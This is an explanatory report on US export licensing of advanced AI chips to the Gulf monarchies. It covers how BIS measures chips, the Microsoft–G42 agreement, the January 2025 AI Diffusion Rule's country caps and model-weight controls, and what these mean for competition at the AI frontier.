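# US AI chip exports to the Gulf states and their effect on competition at the AI frontier

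## Why AI chips need export licences, and how Gulf sales can affect the AI race

The United States uses export licences to control who abroad can buy the most advanced AI chips, the processors (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that companies use to train and run large AI models. The controls began with China in October 2022. A year later, the US government extended them to about 40 more countries, including the six monarchies of the Persian Gulf (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman). It has since begun letting selected buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia import chips in large numbers. Supporters expect these sales to tie two rich states to American technology and give American companies more room to build. Critics worry that Chinese companies will end up using the computing power, or that American companies will be left short of it at home.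 Both sides can be right about different deals, because much depends on who uses the chips.

### Why developers need so many chips

Training a large language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, until it predicts text well. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip still commonly used as a unit of computing power, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. At that speed, one H100 would take about ten years to train GPT-3. Chips in large clusters typically reach less than half their peak speed, and a thousand H100s running at 40% of peak would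 take about nine days.

Frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the best level in the world, have since used more than a thousand times as much computation in a training run as GPT-3 required. A run a thousand times the size of GPT-3's would occupy 100,000 H100s for about three months, not counting the many trial runs researchers use to decide what to train at full size. Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for a given result, which partly makes up for a chip shortage, but a rival that has the chips benefits from them too.

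Serving the finished model takes computing power too. Each token of an answer takes about two operations per weight, a third of what a token takes in training, but serving continues for as long as people use the model. A chatbot's reply may run to a few hundred tokens, while an agent, a model that works through a long task in many steps, can get through millions. Much of the same hardware can do either job, so a promise that a foreign data centre will only serve users does not prevent it from adding to a developer's training capacity. A developer that moves its customers' requests to Abu Dhabi can use the chips this frees in Texas for training.

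### The licence, and the first controls on China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export rules. An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular foreign sale of a controlled item. The bureau can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American equipment, including those made for Nvidia in Taiwan, even if the chips never enter the United States.

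In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed a licence requirement on exports of advanced chips to China. It restated its reasons a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023): models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and China was seeking the chips in order to overtake the American military. These reasons were military, but BIS also cited the statute behind its powers, under which national security requires American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing. That requirement connects the controls to the commercial race between AI developers.

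In a public comment to BIS, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American exporters. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls imposed by only one country, but it kept its controls. The same argument was later made more forcefully about sales to the Gulf.

### How BIS measures a chip

The 2022 controls caught a chip only if it passed two limits, one for processing power and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia stayed within the law by designing chips for China around the second limit, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its guide to the 2023 changes. BIS then dropped the connection speed and redefined processing power as total processing performance (TPP):

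TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times, in trillions per second, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Neural networks consist largely of this operation. The 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. Manufacturers count them the same way, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the figure on a datasheet. The bit length is the size in bits of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths roughly comparable. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values.

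Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but that figure is for sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip some of the zeros. BIS counts only operations on dense matrices, for which the figure is half as large, about 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The result is the same at 8 bits, because the chip performs twice as many operations at half the bit length. At 64 bits the result is only about 4,300, which BIS would ignore.

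A data-centre chip needs a regular licence for the listed countries if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many small chips. The H100 meets both tests, with a TPP more than three times the 4,800 limit and a density of about 19.

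TPP measures only peak arithmetic. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that Nvidia's H200 has the same processing performance as the earlier H100. But the H200 has larger and faster memory, which makes it better at serving users. Two shipments with equal TPP can therefore be worth different amounts to a developer.

### How the Gulf came under the rules

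BIS uses lists called Country Groups to set how strictly it controls exports to each country. Group A:5 contains close partners. D:1 is for countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 is for those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 is for those under a US arms embargo, including China. In October 2023, BIS required licences for advanced chips going to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or in A:6, a second list of friendly states. By CSET's count, this extended the licence requirement to 43 additional countries.

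All six Gulf monarchies were in D:4, the missile list. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* lists them, and *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, uses the UAE as its example of a D:4 country that the change affected. Israel was also in D:4 but was exempt because it was in A:6 as well.

BIS reused lists that it had drawn up for other purposes, but its reason for looking beyond China concerned AI. It wanted to close routes through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI, and it cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The Gulf fitted that description to some extent. CSET found that, among the newly covered countries, Chinese researchers wrote AI papers most often with colleagues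 in Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. But the old lists suited this purpose poorly. They left out Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which BIS added only in November 2026, citing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Diversion is the movement of exported chips to a buyer or country that the licence or rule does not allow.

The written licensing policy was lenient towards the Gulf. BIS would presume approval for buyers in D:1 and D:4 countries, but presume denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. CSET judged that an application to send H100s to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, would probably be denied, while one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud would probably be approved. But every large order now needed a decision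 from Washington, which gave American officials something to bargain with.

The licence requirement stayed in force after the US dropped a January 2025 plan to cap the number of chips going to each country. The UAE moved to Группа A:5 in July 2026, and some buyers there no longer need a licence. The requirement still covers the other five Gulf monarchies, which remain in Group D in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*.

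### What the Gulf buyers bring

Three organisations recur in the deals. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI group controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser; its cloud arm is Core42. MGX is Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, which buys stakes in AI companies and data centres. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in 2025 and owns it. Humain builds data centres and develops its own models.

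The Gulf states attract American companies largely because of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, by Nvidia's figures, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and roughly twice that with servers, networking and cooling. In the United States, a project of this size can wait years for a grid connection. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have gas, strong sun and empty land, and their governments can issue permits quickly when the rulers want a project built. They also have capital, with the state funds of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia managing more than two trillion dollars between them. However, the heat makes cooling harder, and large fixed sites are exposed in a region at risk of war.

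### Four questions to ask of a shipment

The effect of Gulf chip sales on the AI race depends partly on whether American developers get to use the chips. A data centre in Abu Dhabi can add computing power to the American side if it belongs to a hyperscaler (a company that runs cloud data centres worldwide, such as Microsoft or Oracle) or if an American developer rents it under a long contract. Ownership alone does not decide who benefits, because a Gulf company can own every chip and lease them all to OpenAI for years, while an American cloud company can own them and rent them to anyone. The contract for the chips' use matters more, along with the host government's power to interfere with it.

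The Gulf developers G42 and Humain both want models of their own. If they keep chips for themselves and also have the researchers, they could become competitors at the frontier. They could just as well use the computing power to adapt other companies' models for local customers, which would have very little effect on the frontier.

A Chinese developer might get the chips by diversion, in which the hardware leaves the data centre or never arrives there. Remote access is less conspicuous, and means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, usually by renting them. The 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from buying chips for their foreign subsidiaries without a licence, but they could still rent from providers based elsewhere, a gap that CSET noted at the time. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS's guidance had been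 that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Since November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence for chips going to any data centre that it knows will provide companies from China or another embargoed country with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak performance, that many H100s could train GPT-3 in twelve days, but would need more than thirty years for a training run a thousand times as large.

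The effect of a Gulf sale also depends on whether someone in the United States would otherwise have had the chips. When factories cannot meet demand, selling a chip to Riyadh leaves another customer without one. IFP argues that older Nvidia chips made for Chinese buyers would compete with the newer Blackwell generation for the same high-bandwidth memory, logic production and advanced packaging. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) recognised this problem in a January rule on sales to China, which makes licences depend on American customers' supply and on foundry capacity not being diverted. The conflict is more direct for the Gulf, since buyers there want the same new chips as American buyers. It is weaker if American data centres are short of electricity rather than chips, because exporting chips that would have waited in a warehouse for a grid connection takes little computing power away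 from the United States. If the Gulf customer is itself an American developer, the shipment changes where that company computes more than how much computing power it has.

The effect of chip sales on the AI race can differ between buildings on the same campus, or between years of the same contract. The net effect also depends on what would have happened without the sale, which nobody can observe directly.

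### Announced, licensed, delivered, running

Press reports often give a single number for a deal without saying whether the chips have been announced, licensed, delivered or switched on. Announced chips appear in a government or company statement, possibly as a maximum to be reached over several years, and nobody may be committed to buying them. Licensed chips have BIS's permission for export, but the buyer may still lack the money or the building, and the manufacturer may have no stock. Delivered chips have reached the buyer but cannot run until they have power, cooling and a network, and a large site can take many months to switch on in full. Only running chips train models or answer users, so only they affect the race at the time of counting. Counts of announced, licensed or delivered chips are forecasts, of varying quality, of how many will run.

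Chip deals are also hard to compare because they are reported in different units. Governments tend to announce gigawatts of electrical capacity, companies announce dollars, and licences may set a limit in chips or in processing power. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would supply about 700,000 H100s. It would supply fewer of Nvidia's newer chips, which draw more power and do more work. A B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so 100,000 B200s equal about 230,000 H100s by that measure. A chip count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model. BIS has also named some buyers in the UAE as approved entities, which can receive advanced AI chips without a licence, so there is no licensed quantity to compare with what was announced for them.

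## Microsoft and G42: chips in return for cutting Chinese ties, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 G42 wanted more American chips but ran much of its business on Chinese equipment. Huawei, the telecoms and chip company under US sanctions for alleged links to China's military, had supplied G42's technology infrastructure. Biden administration officials were pressing G42 to drop Huawei and its other Chinese partners, according to a New York Times report summarised by Fortune (2023) that November. The licence requirement of October 2023 let US officials delay G42's chip orders until they were satisfied.

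Huawei was the most awkward of G42's several Chinese connections. G42 had also recently bought a stake worth more than $100 million in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE’s AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023). It also worked with BGI, a Chinese genetics company. In March 2023 BIS had put some of BGI's subsidiaries on its Entity List. Foreign organisations on the list need a licence for American goods that others can often buy without one.

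### What Congress alleged, and what G42 gave up

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the same list. He alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies, and that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, was part of a network of companies that supported Chinese military technology. Xiao had held senior posts at a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati company that made spyware. Gallagher warned that hardware and software from Microsoft, Dell and others could pass through G42 to its Chinese affiliates, and that Huawei could use G42's cloud to get computing power it could not buy. His letter did not identify any shipment of American chips that G42 had passed on to China.

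By then G42 had begun to cut its ties with China. Xiao told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not work with both the United States and China, and in February 2024 its investment arm, 42XFund, announced that it had sold all its Chinese investments. Gallagher welcomed the sale (Export Compliance Daily, *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*, 2024).

CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* gives the fullest account of the Chinese investments and hardware that G42 gave up. Four researchers from three American think tanks wrote it after a visit in late 2024, for which the UAE government paid the travel costs of some of the delegation. A senior G42 representative told them that the company had sold its stakes in ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor. G42 valued the Chinese hardware it scrapped at $1.7 billion to $2 billion,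 though one of its staff admitted that a sizable part had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

The sale of the shares looks less convincing. Bloomberg (2024) reported in July 2024 that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over the management of 42XFund, and described the fund as holding stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, also oversees Lunate, so the holdings remained under his control after they left G42. Nobody had made public exactly what G42 promised to do with them.

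How much this matters is debatable. At the reported valuation of $220 billion, $100 million buys less than 0.05% of ByteDance, too little to give either company influence over the other. Huawei equipment in G42's data centres was a more practical danger, because it could have given Chinese intelligence access. But the transfer to Lunate shows that the break with China covered only G42, not everything Sheikh Tahnoon ran.

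### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

On this basis, Microsoft (2024) announced in April that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board, and the two companies agreed to support a $1 billion fund to train developers. G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Much of the $1.5 billion would therefore return to Microsoft as payment for cloud services, as Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) pointed out.

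The security terms are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between Microsoft and G42, which drew it up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. According to the New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, G42 had to stop using Huawei telecoms equipment, ask permission before sharing its technology with other governments or armed forces, and refrain from using the technology for surveillance, while Microsoft could audit how G42 used its products.

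Smith and other Microsoft executives told Reuters how the deal would be enforced (Free Malaysia Today, *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, 2024). G42 would check who its customers were and keep Chinese companies from training models on Microsoft's technology. If it broke the terms, Microsoft could impose financial penalties through arbitration in London and seize G42's assets in many countries, without going through the Emirati courts. This gives the contract some force. But the American government's own leverage was the chip licence, and enforcing the contract was left to Microsoft, which owns part of G42, sits on its board and sells it cloud services.

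The deal had two phases. In the first, G42 could sell Microsoft services that ran on AI chips and use computing power in Microsoft's UAE data centre, but it received no chips of its own. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, stressed that the agreement itself did not authorise any transfer of chips or models. The second phase, which had no fixed date, could include chips and model weights. Smith acknowledged that nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and that a solution was at least a year away. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with restricted entry.

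The prospect of the second phase drew another objection from Congress. In July 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) published a letter from its chairman, Michael McCaul, and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor at the China committee. They wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade American sanctions and export controls. They asked the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the judgements of the US intelligence agencies, to assess those ties before the partnership went further. They also wanted officials to brief them on the intelligence and the safeguards before the second phase began, but they did not ask the administration to cancel the deal.

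### Who runs the hardware

BIS approved a licence in September 2024 covering a data centre that Microsoft operates, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024), which relied on unnamed sources. The licence required Microsoft to keep out people from arms-embargoed countries, anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China, and anyone on the Entity List. It also banned using the chips to train models for people from embargoed countries. As reported, this ban and G42's own promise both concern training. Whether a Chinese company could have paid to run a finished model there depends on how broadly the licence defines access.

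Microsoft operates the computers in data centres built by Emirati companies. When the CSIS researchers visited, Khazna, a data-centre developer that G42 controls, was building two 30-megawatt sites and one 100-megawatt site for Microsoft. The researchers estimated that the three could hold 80,000 to 90,000 H100s. They also noted a complication in Khazna's ownership, because the Emirati telecoms company e& owned the other 40%. In February 2024, the month of G42's Chinese share sale, e& had signed a memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that also mentioned data centres.

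### How many chips Microsoft could send

In November 2025 Microsoft published figures for its AI chips in the UAE, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. Under licences from the Biden administration, it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. These chips had been delivered, but Microsoft did not say how many were running. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, all GB300s from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

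Counting in A100 equivalents makes both numbers look large. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, a little under a third of an H100's, so the first batch equals about 6,800 H100s and the second about 19,000. The number of GB300s in the second batch is smaller still, probably between 5,000 and 8,000, depending on the bit length at which Microsoft compared the chips. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reported that the new licences would nearly triple Microsoft's computing power in the country. By Microsoft's figures, the new chips have 2.8 times the computing power of the old stock, so the total would nearly quadruple once they were all running.

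The two batches together, equivalent to about 26,000 H100s, would take roughly a year to complete a training run a thousand times the size of GPT-3's. That would be useful but slow for a frontier developer. Microsoft instead used the chips to provide AI services, listing models from OpenAI and Anthropic, open-source models, its own models and its AI assistant, Copilot. The customers were Emirati public bodies, companies and consumers, some of whom it served jointly with G42. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2024 that the company was turning away customers who wanted raw chips for training because demand for running models was so strong. Smith told Semafor that Microsoft had been close to running out of capacity in the UAE when the 2025 licences arrived.

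In the AI race, these shipments mainly helped American companies win users in the UAE. They did little for G42's own models, which did not depend on them. G42 was training Jais, its Arabic-English language model, in US data centres on chips from the American company Cerebras.

### How far the break with China can be checked

The Biden administration defended the deal on the grounds that it replaced Huawei with an American supplier. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called this a positive development (Lim 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). Microsoft executives told the CSIS researchers that chip exports could lock the UAE into American technology, because moving software and data to another cloud would be difficult. The researchers were sceptical. Anthropic already ran its models on several clouds, and G42 was writing software that would let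 customers switch between makes of chip without noticing. Whether or not Huawei could supply enough chips, G42 was clearly trying to avoid dependence on any one supplier.

Some of the bargain is fairly easy to verify. Microsoft can check whether Huawei servers have been removed from a building, and it can record which accounts use the chips in its own data centres. It has much less insight into the rest of G42 and no right to information about other Emirati companies. The CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data centre and found security in line with normal commercial practice, but they could not fully verify G42's broader claims. They also doubted that commercial security would stop a determined state. A G42 executive complained to them that compliance was raising costs and losing the company customers, which suggests that the controls had at least some practical effect.

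The most serious allegation concerned events before the bargain. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* said the technology included software for optimising a missile's flight, but that G42 may not have known the purpose and the UAE may have broken no law. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, called for an intelligence review and possible revocation of existing licences, while noting that nobody had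 confirmed the report.

If the story is true, American officials knew about the transfer when they negotiated with G42 and decided to go ahead. The transfer would not show that G42 broke its later promises, but it would weaken the case for relying on hardware inspections, because an inspector who counts every chip in a data centre will not notice an engineer sending software to Huawei.

Abu Dhabi has kept its wider ties with China. EnterpriseAM reported in October 2026 that two Abu Dhabi state funds, ADIA and Mubadala, still invest there. Emirati officials had never offered to end such ties. One told the CSIS researchers that decoupling was necessary "in that isolated part of our economy", meaning sensitive technology, while another called a complete break with China anathema. The remaining investments support critics who say the UAE has kept ties with both the US and China, but the UAE could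 still be keeping its narrower promise on sensitive technology.

The American government has since shown more trust in G42, though its reasons are hard to separate. In November 2025, two years after Xiao's announcement, G42 was still waiting for its own chip licence. By July 2026 it could buy chips without one. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, but the decision also followed Emirati airstrikes on Iran and direct lobbying of the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. In January 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon and others had also agreed to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family, though the White House denies any conflict of interest. The decision is therefore weak evidence that anyone had verified G42's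 break with China. G42's access lapses in April 2027 unless it becomes an American company or gets new approval, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

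## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025: a limit on chips for each country

Microsoft and G42 needed months of talks with Washington to agree terms for a single Emirati company, and Biden administration officials did not want to repeat this for every country that asked for chips. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, they published a standard procedure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes it as a compromise. Officials wanted American chips to spread, because the sales earn money and draw countries away from Chinese suppliers, but they did not want cheap electricity to attract the largest AI data centres to countries outside America's alliances. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in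 the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the second aim as "keeping frontier training at home".

The Trump administration dropped the rule before its main limits took effect, so they never held back a shipment to the Gulf. The limits are still useful for comparison with the much larger deals that followed.

### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted the world into three groups, which commentators called tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 countries in western and northern Europe. Companies based in Tier 1 could install as many chips as they liked within it. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS would review applications to export chips to Tier 3 with a presumption of denial. Tier 2 was every other country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes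 Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

All six Gulf monarchies were in tier 2. So were India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland and the Baltic states. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* infers that being an ally was not enough for tier 1, and that Washington also wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement matched America's.

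The limits were new for much of tier 2. Malaysia, for example, had been buying advanced chips without needing a licence. The Gulf states had needed one since October 2023, so the rule loosened some of their restrictions. Small orders would no longer need a licence, and BIS would presume approval for larger orders up to a published limit. CSIS expected the UAE to welcome the clarity.

### What 790 million TPP would buy

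BIS gave each tier 2 country the same default allocation of 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027, according to the copy of the regulation in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allocation was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would keep a running total of the chips it licensed from January 2025 onwards and refuse further applications once a country reached its limit. A government that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with Washington's could receive up to twice the default allocation, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

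BIS set the limit in processing power, so a country could not get more of it by buying better chips. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s have about as much computing power as 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s. The permitted computing power would stay the same as hardware improved, so CSIS's description of the cap as shrinking is slightly misleading. However, the cap's value relative to the frontier would shrink as developers elsewhere installed more and better chips.

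The cap alone would not have kept frontier training out of tier 2. Running at 40% of peak, 50,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, roughly ten times the computation that CSIS associates with GPT-4 and its contemporaries. A country would have had to put nearly all its chips into one cluster to do this, leaving few to serve users. BIS also wrote separate limits on training.

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. Thirty unrelated buyers ordering the maximum could therefore import as much in one year as the whole country was allowed in three. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, asked BIS to lower this threshold because smugglers could place repeated orders just under it.

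### Two kinds of approved operator

The country cap applied only to buyers that BIS had not approved as data centre operators. Approved operators had their own limits, and their chips did not count towards the host country's allocation, as BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

A company based in tier 1 could become a Universal Validated End User, with permission to build in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. BIS measured these shares by the TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. A hyperscaler with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 70,000 in the UAE, more than the country's default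 allocation. To place the full 25% outside tier 1, it would have had to spread those chips over at least four countries.

G42 could apply to become a National Validated End User, a status that covered one company in one country. Its limit would start at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rise in steps to 5.06 billion in 2027, or from 40,000 H100s to 320,000. In return it would accept many of the terms that American officials had already negotiated with G42, in a much more detailed form. The operator had to:

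- remove Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment from its supply chain, and report joint ventures with Chinese companies;
- meet the security standard that the American government sets for cloud systems holding its most sensitive unclassified data, with an outside audit every year;
- give BIS an inventory of its chips and a list of its customers twice a year;
- show that it could verify that its chips had not left the country.

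For the last of these, BIS suggested timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that a chip is close by. This would have revealed a stolen chip but not a Chinese customer using a chip remotely, so BIS also wanted the customer list.

Because of these routes, the "country cap" did not limit the total number of chips in a country. With a government agreement and one approved national operator, the UAE could have reached the equivalent of 420,000 H100s by 2027, not counting any that Microsoft, Oracle or Google installed there. The rule was stricter about who held the chips and what they did with them than about how many a country had.

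### Limits on training and on model weights

An approved operator could use chips in the Gulf to serve users, but it needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced closed models there, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, was allowed if it took no more than a quarter of the computation used to train the original. G42 could not have avoided the restriction by renting chips in Paris either, because tier 1 buyers who used the new licence exemption had to certify that they would not rent out their chips to train such models for companies based outside tier 1.

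The rule also imposed the first American export control on model weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which no model had reached by January 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt. The threshold for closed models would rise as open models improved, because BIS also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open model.

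Sending controlled model weights to any country would need a licence or an exemption, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient had its headquarters outside tier 1. An American company could still keep the weights in a Gulf data centre that it owned or operated, if the building met the security standards. Microsoft could therefore have run a future OpenAI model in Abu Dhabi, but it would probably have been refused permission to give G42 a copy. The second phase of their partnership had left open such a transfer.

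BIS required operators to store the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those machines. The weights of a large model are a very large file, so copying them over a slow enough connection takes months. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' requests.

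The control also covered models made abroad. If a Gulf company used American chips to train a closed model above the threshold, the weights fell under American export rules, and the company would need a licence to send them to another country. Published weights were exempt, which gave developers in tier 2 a reason to publish. CSIS doubted that the exemption would help them much, because a cloud provider might refuse the job if it could not be sure before training began that the customer would keep a promise to publish.

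### Set against the numbers announced for the UAE

In May 2025, four months after BIS published the rule, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. That would power about 3.5 million H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its equipment, or 70 times the default cap. Reuters reported the same week that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. None of these chips had been licensed or delivered at that point.

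If the chips were B200s, the 500,000 exported each year would have a combined TPP of 18 billion. That is 23 times the default cap, which was meant to cover three years.

The gap narrows once the approved operators are included. G42's share, 100,000 B200s or about 230,000 H100s a year, would have exceeded a national operator's final limit of 320,000 H100s during the second year. The American companies' share, 400,000 B200s a year, equals about 910,000 H100s. They would have needed the equivalent of 13 million H100s together to keep that within 7% of their computing power. CSIS cites a projection by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that American labs and hyperscalers would have 14.3 million AI accelerators of all kinds in the United States by the end of 2025. One year's imports might just have fitted within the 7% limit, but only if nearly every large American operator had put its full 7%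 in the UAE.

The Biden and Trump plans both left most of the Gulf's chips with American companies. They differed in scale and in whether a single Gulf country could become one of the main places where those companies do their computing.

### The argument over caps

Supporters thought that the scarcity of AI chips gave Washington leverage. Biden officials saw no evidence that China could export them in large numbers. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and that China was still smuggling in Western ones for its own use. A Gulf state that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips would therefore have to accept American security terms. This leverage could fade as Chinese production grew. It was most useful against countries with the money and ambition to build very large data centres, which in tier 2 meant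 a handful of states, notably the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

The other argument for caps was that they would help keep AI training in the United States. Anthropic warned that large-scale AI infrastructure could move overseas, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had. Anthropic had a stake in this because the caps would hold back its foreign competitors, but support also came from beyond the companies that stood to gain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, endorsed the rule's security aims in its comment, CNAS (2025), but noted that the rule's complexity worried partner countries. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, later asked the Trump administration to keep incentives for companies to hold most of their frontier training capacity in the United States.

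The percentage limits would have required little change from the industry as a whole at first because, by SemiAnalysis's figures, more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in tier 1. Individual companies had more to lose. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably break the 7% limit. Oracle's *America Last* (2025) called the rule "incomprehensible and unworkable".

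Some of the complaints about paperwork were fair. CSIS counted 19 requirements for approved operators, and a national operator would need four government departments to agree. Ordinary applicants had to attach a purchase order, and their licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four. Delay is expensive for a company that has borrowed billions to build a data centre. CSIS expected owners waiting for approval to lease their buildings to American hyperscalers, which could fill them immediately. That would have been costly for Gulf developers, but it would have given American companies control of more of the computing power.

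Nvidia and AMD argued that the caps would push countries towards Chinese technology. Microsoft also objected, though it stood to gain as an approved operator. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on America for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The European Commission complained that the rule made dozens of countries second-tier partners.

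CSIS thought tier 2 countries were unlikely to switch to Huawei immediately, but worried that they would gradually design modest chips of their own and build on open Chinese models. This is plausible for India or Brazil, which the caps would have restricted for the first time. It is less convincing for the Gulf, where buyers already needed case-by-case licenses and kept asking for more Nvidia chips.

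### Dropped in 2025, repealed in 2026

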